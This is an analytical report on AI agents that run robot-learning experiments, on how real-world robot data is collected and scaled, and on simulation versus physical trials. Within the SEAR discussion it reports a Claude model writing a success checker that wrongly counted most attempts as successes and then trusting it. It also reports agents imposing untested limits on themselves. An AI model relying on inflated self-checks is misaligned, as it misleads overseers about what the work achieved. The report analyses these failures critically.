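Xiao and colleagues report a 99 percent success rate on tasks that include fitting pins into 4-millimetre holes, cutting a zip tie, and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. They count a trial as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries, or nine tries in total. If the tries were independent, a policy with only a 40 percent chance of success on each try would have a 99 percent chance of completing the task within nine.

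The attempts aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and adjust. Xiao and colleagues reasonably argue that working robots need to recover from mistakes. It's fine if a robot takes three pushes to seat a pin, but retries help much less when a failure does damage, such as when a screw goes in crooked and strips its thread.

For pin insertion, the agents had to achieve 50 successes in a row. A streak of that length shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that a policy fails less than about 6 percent of the time. It is weaker evidence if the agent keeps testing until it gets such a streak.

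The agents also did much better at Push-T in simulation than on physical robots. All three agents, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved the task in a simulator by writing rules for the robot to follow. Two reached a 95 percent success rate in about two hours, and the third took twice as long. Two of the three failed on real arms. On a real table, friction and the block's movements vary from one attempt to the next, so it is harder to tell whether a change to the program has helped. Xiao and colleagues therefore encouraged agents to combine rules with trained networks in the later tasks.

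### Eight robots for the price of more than eight

Adding robots sped up the research, but by much less than the number of robots:

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Speed-up | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5x | From 5 to 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.2x | From 1.5 to 5.3 hours |

Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* reports that Push-T took about three hours with four robots. Adding the last four robots therefore saved only about an hour.

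One reason is that each agent in a larger team spends more of its time summarising what the others have done, while its robot stands idle. Robots also stand idle while agents read logs, write code or wait for the language model to respond. The agents' use of tokens, which AI companies charge for, rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots up to four, and much faster beyond that. A laboratory in a hurry might accept the extra cost, but the result shows that it is easier to divide attempts among robots than to divide the search for ideas. Eight agents that start together may try similar things, and an improvement that builds on an earlier one cannot be made until the earlier one has been found.

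### Is the agent learning, or just trying again?

An agent's success rate can climb over several hours because the agent is learning, or because it tries many programs and keeps whichever happens to score best. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate these two explanations. They compared one long session with the best of three short sessions that together took the same time. They also compared agents that kept a library of programs and notes from earlier tasks with agents that started afresh. A separate program then graded the finished policies from starting positions that the agents hadn't seen.

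Wang and colleagues say that none of the reports on four earlier systems and seven newer ones includes both the comparison with restarts and the comparison without a library. This makes it hard to know how much of the systems' improvement came from experience. Of the four earlier systems, CaP-X tests and improves coding agents that write robot programs, ASPIRE and RATs build libraries of skills through practice or play, and Waddle lets agents control physical arms as they go.

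SEAR found that agents do learn, though less reliably than a single rising curve would suggest. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 46.9 percent after one two-hour session per task and on 48.5 percent with the best of three 40-minute attempts. It usually found its first success within the length of a short attempt, so the longer session did not help. Moonshot's Kimi K3 usually needed almost an hour and a half to find its first success, and it scored 30.1 percent in long sessions but only 6.4 percent in short ones.

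Libraries could raise or lower scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9 percent on these tasks with no library, 42.4 percent with its own, and 60.6 percent with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. In another experiment, Claude wrote a program to check whether it had placed objects correctly. The program marked 699 attempts as successful, 91 percent of them wrongly. Claude stored the checker's verdict as a fact and relied on it in every later session. That run's final score was 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent for two other runs with the same set-up.

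In the part of SEAR that most resembles robotics research, an agent trained a VLA on successful attempts by programs it had written. The VLA outperformed the program it was trained on in only 15 of 305 simulated tasks. But when the camera was moved, the VLA succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the programs. Agents could therefore turn their programs into a network with different strengths, but the network could rarely do something the programs couldn't.

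### From practice to a table that somebody else has set

Wang and colleagues also tested agents on two real arms with five tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, Push-T, standing a cup upright, stacking blocks and spelling a word with lettered cubes. An agent practised each task for up to 12 hours and had to learn to reset the scene by itself. On every task except stacking, practice ended early, after ten successes in a row. A person then arranged new scenes for the test.

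Six practice runs ended with ten straight successes, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on four. The agents' own resets had produced the practice scenes, which were mostly easy. For example, Opus 5 practised on 64 Push-T scenes, of which only 10 required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed trials and found none in which the task was physically impossible. Most had stopped because of a rule the agent had written for itself, often after a single mishap. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, decided that the arm could reach no further than 49 centimetres and never tested that rule again, although the arm could reach 56 centimetres with the gripper tilted.

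These scores belong to code-as-policy, a method in which a language model writes an ordinary program that then controls the robot. The program is fast, but if it meets something unexpected the model is no longer there to help. In agent-as-policy, the model stays in the loop and chooses each command as the task proceeds. For one of the two models tested both ways, this made an enormous difference:

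| Model | Finished program | Model acting live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | Not tested |

Astra looked at the scene about once per movement, and in at least 9 of its 25 live trials it used a new image to detect and correct a mistake. Fable 5.1 received the same instructions but wrote scripts that issued almost all of its commands, so in effect it went back to code-as-policy.

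Acting live is slow. Across all models, the median live trial took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program. Astra's median for live Push-T was 38 minutes. The measured improvement is also based on a single practice run in each mode, with five test scenes per task for the live version and ten for the programs, so the exact figures could easily change. The finding that acting live works better is more believable, because other researchers have found the same thing. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues in which an agent that decided after each step succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a program written in advance.

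Astra's result is also early evidence for Binder's argument that a sufficiently capable AI could simply operate a robot. A general model controlled two robot arms well enough to spell a word, with help from software that identified objects and calculated joint angles. But the model had about 47 hours of practice across the five tasks, far more than a person would need for tasks like putting a banana in a bowl, and none of the tasks depends much on touch.

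Fable 5.1 has also controlled a Sharpa Wave, the 22-joint hand with thousands of touch sensors. In two and a half hours, it learned to type digits on a number pad at more than five keys a second. It then typed the first hundred digits of pi three times with one mistake in total. That is impressively fast for a robot hand, although pressing a key requires much less careful control of force than inserting a plug.

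### How much faster thinking would help

SEAR provides a rare measurement of how an AI-run robotics experiment spends its time. In the practice sessions for the finished programs, the robots spent only 34 to 42 percent of the time carrying out attempts. The rest went mostly on reading, writing code and waiting for the model. If a model that thought instantly eliminated all of that remaining time, the robots would finish the same attempts 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast.

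That is much less than the 19-fold gain in Project Fetch, where hardly anything had to move. To go faster still, an agent would have to learn more from each attempt or make fewer attempts on a real robot. Amazon researchers tried to reduce real-robot attempts in *SimEX* (2026), whose agents experiment first in a simulator that they treat as roughly accurate. The agents then needed only 10 minutes with a real robot to learn skills such as folding towels and scanning barcodes, without any demonstrations.

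A Berkeley team uses simulation in a similar way, according to an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (张, 2026, *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*). The researchers gave Astra a video of a real robot using a sponge to wipe ink off a metal rod. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation of the scene, including the way the sponge deformed. Agents then wrote a control program and improved it in the simulation, and the real robot used it to wipe the rod. In one test, the robot knocked the rod over because the agents had misjudged its weight. After the team gave them the video of the failure, the agents corrected the simulation and the program.

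According to the same article, Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, has used this approach to update about 30 percent of its American robots, and each robot can sort more than 15,000 extra packages a year. Goldberg's figures for the company, over 100 million packages in 22 years of recorded data, imply a rate of about 500 packages an hour, so the gain is about 30 hours' work per robot per year. That is welcome in a business with small margins, but it is an ordinary engineering improvement.

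### Who picks up the letter S?

In these projects, AI wrote the code, adjusted the settings and worked out why attempts had failed, usually without help. People chose the tasks, assembled the equipment, decided what counted as success and did odd jobs that are easy to overlook.

While Opus 5 was practising spelling "SEAR", it lost three of the letters over the edge of the table: first the S, about two hours later the E, and by the ninth hour the R. It wrote in its notes that it couldn't complete the word without the S, yet it carried on for seven and a half more hours and made 62 of its 101 attempts in that time. Anyone in the room could have put the S back in a few seconds. Practice also wore through the rubber pads on some grippers, which a person has to replace. ENPIRE's second stage runs without human intervention, but people still looked after the fleet, and Xiao and colleagues thank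 five of them by name.

This help takes little skill, and one technician could probably look after many robots. Judging success is harder to delegate. Jiaming Wang's *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which a robot attempted tasks, software judged each step, and a coding agent proposed repairs. Early on, the agent was stuck until people corrected the judging software to report when no camera could see the target. The agent then asked for a way to choose better viewpoints, found a bug that had marked the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, and built a skill for looking around.

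Agents or learning from logs could change four of the five parts of Wang's system, but only people changed the part that handled judgment and memory. In their review of related work for SEAR, Wang and colleagues cite the project as one where 123 rounds failed to solve a single target task. Together with Claude's faulty placement checker, this suggests that unsupervised agents currently go wrong more from relying on bad measurements than from writing bad code.

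### A test of general research ability

This work is useful robotics engineering, but it falls well short of what the fast forecasts assume. People chose problems that looked solvable and supplied a way to check the answers, and the ideas that helped most in ENPIRE came from existing research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives a preliminary answer of no, even though experiments in AI research need no robot.

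Benchmarks can test parts of the job. *RLE-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents four kinds of robot-learning work, including training policies and designing mechanisms, and grades them with hidden tests. Its developers call it a qualifying exam and acknowledge that it runs entirely in simulation and covers only part of what robot-learning engineers do. In *Late Autumn* (2026), agents tuned the software that directs 100 simulated robots around one warehouse. The researchers then retested the tuned software under changed conditions, such as a different layout or number of robots, which can show whether an agent found a better method or only one that suits the original warehouse.

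A stronger test would start with a broad aim, such as halving the number of demonstrations a robot needs for a new task. Agents and experienced roboticists would get the same robots for the same number of hours, and each side would hand over a finished method. Other people would then choose new tasks and a different robot, set up the scenes and measure the results. They would repeat the whole contest several times, because SEAR's runs with the same set-up often had very different results, and they would record every time somebody helped.

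If the agents' method clearly beat the roboticists' on those new tasks, that would be direct evidence that AI can advance robot learning in general. The closest existing result is much smaller. ENPIRE's agents wrote notes on what they had learned about inserting pins, and agents given those notes then reached a high success rate at inserting graphics cards, a similar task on identical arms.

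## How real-world robot data is collected and what more of it buys

The agents that practised pin insertion and spelling each learned a few tasks on one kind of arm. A policy for many tasks in many buildings has so far needed recordings from a wide range of places, and automated researchers would need such recordings too unless they found an algorithm that learns from much less data. The time needed to collect the recordings depends on who or what makes them.

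### Steering a robot

Teleoperation data is the easiest to use. An operator controls a robot by moving a pair of small control arms or wearing a headset. The recording comes from the same kind of robot that will later run the policy, so nobody has to convert human movements into robot movements.

Collecting this data is also slow. Google's RT-1 project, published in 2022, used 13 robots over 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations, or roughly 28 per robot per working day. DROID, an academic dataset from 2024, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to record 350 hours of data, although most of them had other work to do. Li Yuan (2026) points out in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article for the Chinese outlet GeekPark, that each additional operator usually needs another expensive robot.

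Generalist, an American start-up that builds robot models, says people move more slowly and less fluidly when they operate a robot remotely, because they feel no forces, see the scene poorly and have to cope with a delay. A policy that copies their movements learns to be slow as well.

### Grippers without a robot

A person can instead hold the robot's gripper and do the task directly. The usual device has two fingers, a trigger and a camera. Software uses the images to calculate how the gripper moved, and a robot arm with the same gripper can later reproduce the path.

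In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024), four people used such grippers to collect the data for two tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon. The team planned 3,200 demonstrations, so if the afternoon lasted five hours, each person recorded about 160 an hour, several times what an RT-1 robot yielded in a day. About a tenth of the team's recordings were unusable. The tracking software can fail where there is little visual detail, such as in front of a blank wall.

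Generalist has taken this approach furthest with its "Data Hands", which Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* describes as wearable grippers that record small movements and images while people do manual work. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, with more than 10,000 hours added each week from thousands of devices and robots. By April 2026 the total was over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years of continuous footage, compared with about one year in the largest dataset Goldberg knew of when he described the data gap.

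People record for only part of the day, however. Ding Yan, joint chief technology officer of the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, estimated that a competitor would need about 1,000 people for most of a year to collect 270,000 hours of data, after spending four to six months making the devices. That is 270 hours per person, or about an hour and a half per working day over nine months. Travel, setup and discarded clips presumably take up much of the rest of the day.

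A handheld gripper records nothing about the robot's arm. The person holding it may twist a wrist into a position the robot can't reach, or push with a force its motors can't supply. Most such devices also record little or no touch data. Generalist therefore adds about an hour of data from the actual robot for each task.

### Cameras on workers

Video from a camera on a worker's head is cheaper still, because the worker can do an ordinary job with both hands free. But the video is hard to turn into something a robot can copy.

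*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA-led study, used 20,854 hours of such video from 9,869 places, including homes, flower shops, electronics repair shops and woodworking shops. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand. A second program converted those points into the 22 joint angles of a Sharpa robot hand, so that the model could be trained to predict robot movements from video of people. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier for teleoperators, collecting all the video would have cost about $417,000 in wages.

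The estimated hand positions are noisy, partly because objects hide the fingers, but finger movements matter a great deal. When the team trained a model only on wrist movement, the robots often gripped tools too weakly or closed their hands too early.

Some collectors use extra equipment to record movements more accurately. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists EgoDex, which contains 829 hours of finger movements across 194 tasks, recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset. Genesis AI (2026) pairs a data-collection glove with a robot hand built to match a human one, so that the recorded movements need less conversion. But a headset doesn't record how hard the fingers press. *Ego2Contact* (2026) tries to predict touch from first-person video, which can work only where the forces leave a visible trace.

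### What a thousand robots could record

Robots that do paid work can record data as a by-product. The most valuable data often comes from moments when a person steps in. If a robot is about to jam a plug against the socket and an operator takes over, the recording shows how to recover from a mistake that the robot's own policy makes. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such recoveries.

Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, argues that whoever deploys robots first will win, because their data will improve the robots and lead to more deployments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, reports this "data flywheel" argument from a conference at which Pathak gave no figures for it. An invented fleet of 1,000 robots gives some idea of the quantities. Suppose the aim is 500,000 hours, a teleoperated robot yields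 five usable hours per shift, and people have to correct a working robot 2 percent of the time:

| What the 1,000 robots do | Hours recorded per week | Time to reach 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, one shift, five days a week | 25,000 | 20 weeks |
| Teleoperation, two shifts, five days a week | 50,000 | 10 weeks |
| Paid work, 16 hours a day, every day | 112,000 | 4.5 weeks |
| The same paid work, counting only corrections | 2,240 | More than 4 years |

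Most of the data in the third row, which looks best, would show the same few jobs going well, and that teaches a policy very little. Data in the fourth row would be much more useful per hour, but the amount shrinks as the robots improve. Even at 112,000 hours a week, this fleet would need 150 years to match Goldberg's 100,000 years of data, so one fleet of this size can't close the gap by volume alone.

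A company can collect data from robots at work only once the robots are good enough for customers to accept, and that data then comes mainly from jobs the robots could already do.

### Robots that practise alone

If robots could practise without people, the number of operators would no longer limit data collection. Google tried this in 2016 with what became known as the arm farm, where 6 to 14 robot arms tried to grasp objects from bins for about two months. They made about 800,000 attempts in roughly 3,000 robot-hours, or one per robot every 13 or 14 seconds.

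The task made this possible because an object that slipped from the gripper fell back into the bin, so the scene reset itself. The system judged success by checking whether the gripper had closed completely and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after the gripper dropped whatever it was holding. People only had to replace objects and switch the system on. The grippers wore unevenly, so the policy also had to cope with small differences between arms.

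Few household tasks reset themselves. A robot that has cracked an egg, for example, can't practise on the same egg again. Laboratories that rely on autonomous practice therefore tend to choose tasks that are easy to reset, so their data is less varied than you would expect from the number of attempts.

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, collected varied data by sending mobile robots around office buildings. One AI model described a robot's camera images, and another suggested tasks involving the objects in them and rejected any that broke safety rules. The robot then attempted a task with a scripted program or a learned policy, or a person teleoperated it. Over seven months, with up to 20 robots running at once, the system recorded 77,000 attempts at more than 6,000 different tasks. One person could supervise three to five robots.

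Most of those attempts failed, so AutoRT was better at finding new tasks than at completing them. The scripted program made about 95 percent of the attempts and succeeded only about a fifth of the time, whereas the teleoperators usually succeeded. Failures are useful for reinforcement learning, but a policy that learns by imitation needs successful attempts to copy.

Current systems have made the most progress on resetting and judging. ENPIRE's agents automated both with their own programs, but SEAR's lost letters and faulty placement checker show that either can still fail.

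The number of people a large fleet needs depends on how often its robots get stuck. Suppose 1,000 robots practise for 20 hours a day, each gets stuck once every 50 hours, and a technician takes ten minutes to walk over and fix the problem. That makes 400 rescues a day, enough work for eight or nine technicians. If the robots got stuck every two hours instead, the fleet would need more than 200 technicians. Breakages would add to their work.

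### Data centres and paid chores

China has put large sums into the first of these methods. In 2024 the Shanghai company AgiBot opened a data-collection centre with about 100 robots in mock homes, shops and factories, where people teleoperate them to do everyday jobs. The dataset it released afterwards contains about a million attempts, or nearly 3,000 hours. That is only about 30 hours per robot, though AgiBot has presumably recorded far more than it released. Chinese local governments and state-backed companies have since planned or opened dozens of similar centres.

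These centres produce precise data for particular robots, which may lose some of its value when a manufacturer changes the robot's hand. They also concentrate the recording in a few buildings. A mock kitchen can be rearranged every day, but it still won't provide the variety found across real kitchens. Chen Kai, the founder of a Chinese robotics start-up, told Li Yuan's outlet that investors had thought human recordings would be hard to transfer to robots, but that Generalist's results had persuaded them the approach was worth funding.

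Other companies pay people to record manual work. In southern India in 2025, workers for a data company folded hand towels for hours with cameras on their heads, and had to delete clips with small mistakes. Data companies also pay people in many countries to film chores in their own homes, so the footage covers thousands of different kitchens and the companies don't have to rent buildings.

Recordings of mistakes may be worth keeping. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA and co-led *EgoScale*, suspects that the fumbles and recoveries in Generalist's recordings are an important reason its robots can recover from mistakes. If he is right, the towel folders were deleting some of their most useful work, and buyers who pay only for flawless clips are missing valuable data.

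### What more recordings have bought

Developers measure the benefit of more data by prediction error or by how well a real robot does the task. Prediction error is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement a person made in a recording the model wasn't trained on. It is much easier to measure, because it needs no robot, but it can be misleading. For example, most of a recording of someone inserting a plug is movement through empty air. A model could predict that part almost perfectly and still get the last two millimetres wrong.

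Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often didn't match how the robots performed, so they relied on people to score more than 15,000 robot trials. Testers compared several policies in random order from identical starting positions, which reduced the chance that they would favour one.

The main finding was that variety mattered far more than repetition. With demonstrations from 32 places, each with a different object, policies for all four tasks succeeded in about 85 to 93 percent of trials in new places. Beyond about 50 demonstrations per place, more repetitions hardly helped. In another test, the team raised the total number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400 without adding places or objects, and performance stopped improving at about 800.

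The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of places removed about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many as it had used to reach about 0.93. At 50 demonstrations each, that is about 60,000 demonstrations, which one person could record in under 400 hours at the pace of that afternoon. Getting access to 1,191 different rooms would be harder than recording the demonstrations. The team hasn't tested the prediction, and none of its tasks is as delicate as inserting a plug. One of them is pulling a charger out of a power strip, which is much easier than pushing it in.

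Later results come from far larger datasets, but developers have mostly measured them on their own models. The prediction error of Generalist's GEN-0 follows a power law, L(D) = (D꜀/D)^α, where D is the number of recorded movements used in training, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted to each task. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21 percent. More general training also raised task success in the company's robot tests, where evaluators didn't know which model they were watching, but the formula describes only the prediction error.

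The benefit of more data also depended on the size of the model. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as data was added, while those with seven billion kept improving. A laboratory that tested only a small model could wrongly conclude that more data would not help.

Zheng and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. As the hours increased, the average score on five tasks with a robot hand rose from 0.30 to 0.71. These scores give partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. On the bottle task, for instance, grasping the bottle earns 0.1 and turning the cap three times earns another 0.5.

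Their formula for prediction error is L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), with D in hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. As printed, the formula gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so D is probably in thousands of hours. Even with that correction, the formula reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

Zheng and colleagues' finding of "no evidence of diminishing returns" holds only per doubling of data. The step from 10,000 to 20,000 hours brought an improvement about as large as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, but took ten times as many additional hours of recordings. Zheng and colleagues also found that prediction error closely tracked robot performance. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *EgoScale* compares one kind of model at five data sizes,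 and both measures improve steadily with size, so they are bound to be correlated. Prediction error could still be a poor way to choose between two different algorithms.

In experiments by Kareer and colleagues, human video helped only after the model had trained on diverse robot data. It then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the videos. Physical Intelligence suggests this is because the model represents human and robot movements more similarly as the robot data becomes more diverse. Zheng and colleagues connected human and robot movements with much less robot data, using 4 hours of teleoperation and 50 hours of people doing similar tasks in front of the same cameras. After that, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough to score 0.88 at folding a shirt.

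### From 64 to 99 percent

The most striking success rates are Generalist's, for its April 2026 model, GEN-1. The company measured all of them, using about an hour of robot data for each task:

| Task | GEN-0 without general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Comparing the first two columns is a fair test of general training, because the model is otherwise the same. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is much harder to interpret, because Generalist roughly doubled its data but also used more computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning from the robots' own attempts. The widely quoted averages of 64 and 99 percent come from only these three tasks, and the company says other tasks it tried didn't reach 99 percent.

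Generalist's next model needs even less practice on a new task. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a robot that receives one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then tries the task with no further training. The robot succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small adjustments to the model, the success rate rose to 83 percent.

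That looks like the sample efficiency Davidson hopes for, but it came after eight months of general training on a very large collection of recordings. Generalist compares it to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Fan is cautiously optimistic but warns that the result depends on how close the new tasks are to the ones in training. Working a zip on an unfamiliar pencil case is a much easier test than learning a trade the model has never seen. No outside group has repeated the measurements.

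Training on robots' own attempts can improve them in ways that more demonstrations don't. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 on demonstrations, operators' corrections and recordings of its own successes and failures. The company reported that this more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. GEN-1 likewise folds boxes faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which imitation alone would be unlikely to produce.

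### Would the next million hours matter?

Generalist claims that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its evidence is that prediction error keeps falling as it trains on more recordings, and that it can collect them quickly. This supports the view that more data helps, at least so far. But Generalist also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. When it compared eight training sets from different suppliers and collection styles, combining two of one supplier's sets gave a higher prediction error than either set alone.

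Those who stress variety have the better-controlled evidence, from Lin and colleagues, although it covers only four simple tasks, with a separate policy for each. One reader of Levine's essay on substitute data makes a similar point about general models, arguing that language models learn from a huge number of subjects and languages, whereas robot datasets usually contain a handful of set-ups. Goldberg's parcel-sorting robots, which have 22 years of data on essentially one job, also fit this view.

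A third group expects better learning algorithms to make large data collections much less important. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI's next leap will come from agents that keep learning as they operate in the world, rather than from more human-made data. Google's robot arms provide an encouraging precedent. In 2018, arms trained with a new reinforcement learning method, QT-Opt, grasped unfamiliar objects 96 percent of the time after about 600,000 attempts. With the earlier method, the same kind of robot succeeded 78 percent of the time after 900,000 attempts. QT-Opt needed a third less data and failed less than a fifth as often, but it still took hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn one skill.

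Most existing studies can't separate the effect of volume from the effect of variety, because their larger datasets are also more varied. *EgoScale*'s video averages about two hours per place, so cutting it to 1,000 hours probably removes most of the places too. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) compares 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of a large collection of first-person video, with each smaller set contained in the next. This is a careful way to measure the benefit of a bigger collection, but variety again grows with volume.

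A better experiment would vary the hours of data and the number of places separately. Researchers could train the same model separately on four datasets: 10,000 hours from 10,000 places, 10,000 hours from 500 places, and 1,000 hours from each of those two groups of places. They would then repeat all four runs with a second learning algorithm. People outside the laboratory would choose new places and tasks, including some tasks that depend on contact, and count successes on real robots.

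If robots trained on 1,000 hours of recordings from 10,000 places did nearly as well as those trained on 10,000 hours, companies should stop buying repeated recordings and record in more places. If more hours from the same 500 places still improved performance, the case for the data centres would be stronger. The second algorithm would matter most if it matched the first with a tenth of the recordings and kept that advantage on the contact tasks.

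The physical part of this experiment would be fairly short. Even 15,000 trials, as many as Lin and colleagues ran, would take ten robot arms about 17 hours at 40 seconds per trial, plus the time to reset the scenes and move the arms between places. Training the models would take longer and cost more, but AI researchers could do that part without using a robot. The recordings would be harder to get because the largest collections belong to companies that use them to compete.

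## How far simulation can replace physical trials

Attempts in a simulator are computations, so AI researchers could run as many as their chips allow, without repairing robots or putting plugs back. A million attempts would occupy one real arm for almost four months, but 4,000 simulated arms moving at normal speed would finish them in about 42 minutes. If simulated practice taught as much as real practice, much of the sceptical case about robot control would no longer hold. Whether it does depends mainly on how well simulators reproduce contact between objects.

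### One step of a simulator

A physics simulator advances in steps of perhaps two thousandths of a second. At each step it adds up the forces on every object from gravity and the motors, checks which objects are touching, and calculates the contact forces that stop them from passing through each other. It then divides the total force on each object by the object's mass to get its acceleration, and uses that to calculate the speed and position from which the next step starts.

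Simulation works well for an arm moving through empty air, because engineers know the length and mass of each part. Contact is much harder to simulate. In the usual model of friction, two surfaces stick until the sideways force exceeds μN, where N is the force pressing them together and μ is the friction coefficient. Suppose a gripper squeezes a plug with 10 newtons from each side and μ is 0.5. The two pads can then resist 10 newtons in total. If the robot pushes the plug against the wall with 20 newtons, the plug slides back through the grip. If μ were 1.1, the pads could resist 22 newtons and the plug would stay put. A simulation with the wrong μ can therefore predict the opposite of what happens, and few people ever measure μ.

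Real contact is also more complicated than this formula. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that materials deform under pressure and friction changes with speed, but most simulators save computing time by treating objects as perfectly rigid and contacts as a few points. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid plug's position and orientation, while a crumpled towel might need thousands. A simulated movement can therefore look right but be physically wrong, as the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out.

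Engineers sometimes choose an unrealistic number on purpose, because a policy may not be able to learn in the most accurate simulator. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes an earlier training set-up in which the gripper's pads had a friction coefficient of 100. In the plug example, those pads could hold 2,000 newtons, the weight of about 200 kilograms. Any squeeze held the object, even if the grasp was bad, so training was easy but produced grasps that couldn't work on a real robot. When the team made the pads much more slippery, policies trained from scratch learned nothing. The team settled on a coefficient of 2, which is probably still too high for most rubber pads.

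### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

Domain randomisation is the most common way to cope with physical values that nobody knows exactly. If the friction between a robot's foot and the floor could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, engineers might draw a new value between 0.3 and 1.2 for every simulated attempt. A policy that works across the whole range should also work on the real floor, since its friction falls within that range. Engineers vary masses, motor strength, delays and lighting in the same way.

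The ranges matter a great deal. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave this job to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time. It first wrote a reward for a four-legged robot that had to walk at 2 metres a second. The system then tested the resulting policy in simulation to find the values at which it could still walk, which for friction was anything from 0 to 10. Within those limits, GPT-4 chose what to vary and by how much. The real robot's speed depended heavily on the choice, even though the reward stayed the same:

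| Randomisation during training | Average real speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
| Ranges that people had chosen for an earlier project | 1.35 |
| The full range in which the first policy could walk | 1.43 |
| Ranges GPT-4 chose within those limits | 1.66 |
| Ranges GPT-4 chose without seeing the limits | 0.09 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so the order of the second and third rows means little. The last row's result is clear, because 15 of its 16 policies moved so jerkily that the team scored them as zero. Very wide ranges also make a policy use more force than it needs on an ordinary floor, because it has to be ready for almost any floor.

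GPT-4 replaced some skilled human work here, but not the physical trials. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell from simulation which of GPT-4's 16 sets of ranges would produce the best policy, so they tested all 16 policies on the real robot.

Randomisation also can't correct errors in a simulator's equations. *World Models* (2026), another survey, notes that randomisation varies the numbers inside a physics engine whose basic assumptions may not match reality. For example, if the engine models a cable as rigid, no friction value will make it bend.

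### Why walking transfers better than handling

For walking, even an inaccurate simulator can be good enough. Ma and colleagues also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator couldn't reproduce how a soft, bouncy ball behaves. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a loose strap guarded against falls. The task was easier in the laboratory because the simulation had included a wide range of disturbances. In outdoor tests, the robot stayed on the ball for more than four minutes.

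The same method was much less consistent when a robot hand had to turn a cube in its fingers for 20 seconds. The best policy managed about one and a half turns, compared with half a turn for a human-designed policy. But across all the policies, the standard deviation was 76 percent of the average rotation, while for walking it was 15 percent of the average speed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hand had no camera or touch sensors and had to infer everything from its joint angles.

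There are good reasons to expect a difference between walking and handling objects, though. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, which doesn't move, and if one foot slips, the next step can correct for it. A hand touches objects whose weight and friction are unfamiliar, and a single slip may make it drop them. A centimetre's error can also be tolerable in a footstep, but it keeps a plug from going into its socket. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that simulating contact in simplified form keeps policies from learning to use touch, which the hardest manual jobs require.

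Transfer from simulation to real robots sometimes works for handling objects, and Aljalbout and colleagues list successes in assembly and in moving objects within a hand. However, it is harder to rely on. For example, all three of ENPIRE's agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two of them failed on real arms.

### Simulators that learn from video

A learned world model replaces the equations with a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement. The network trains on recordings of real robots. To simulate an attempt, the policy chooses a movement, the network generates the next images, and the policy responds to those images as if they were real. The network can learn from video how towels fold, so nobody has to measure friction or describe a towel's shape.

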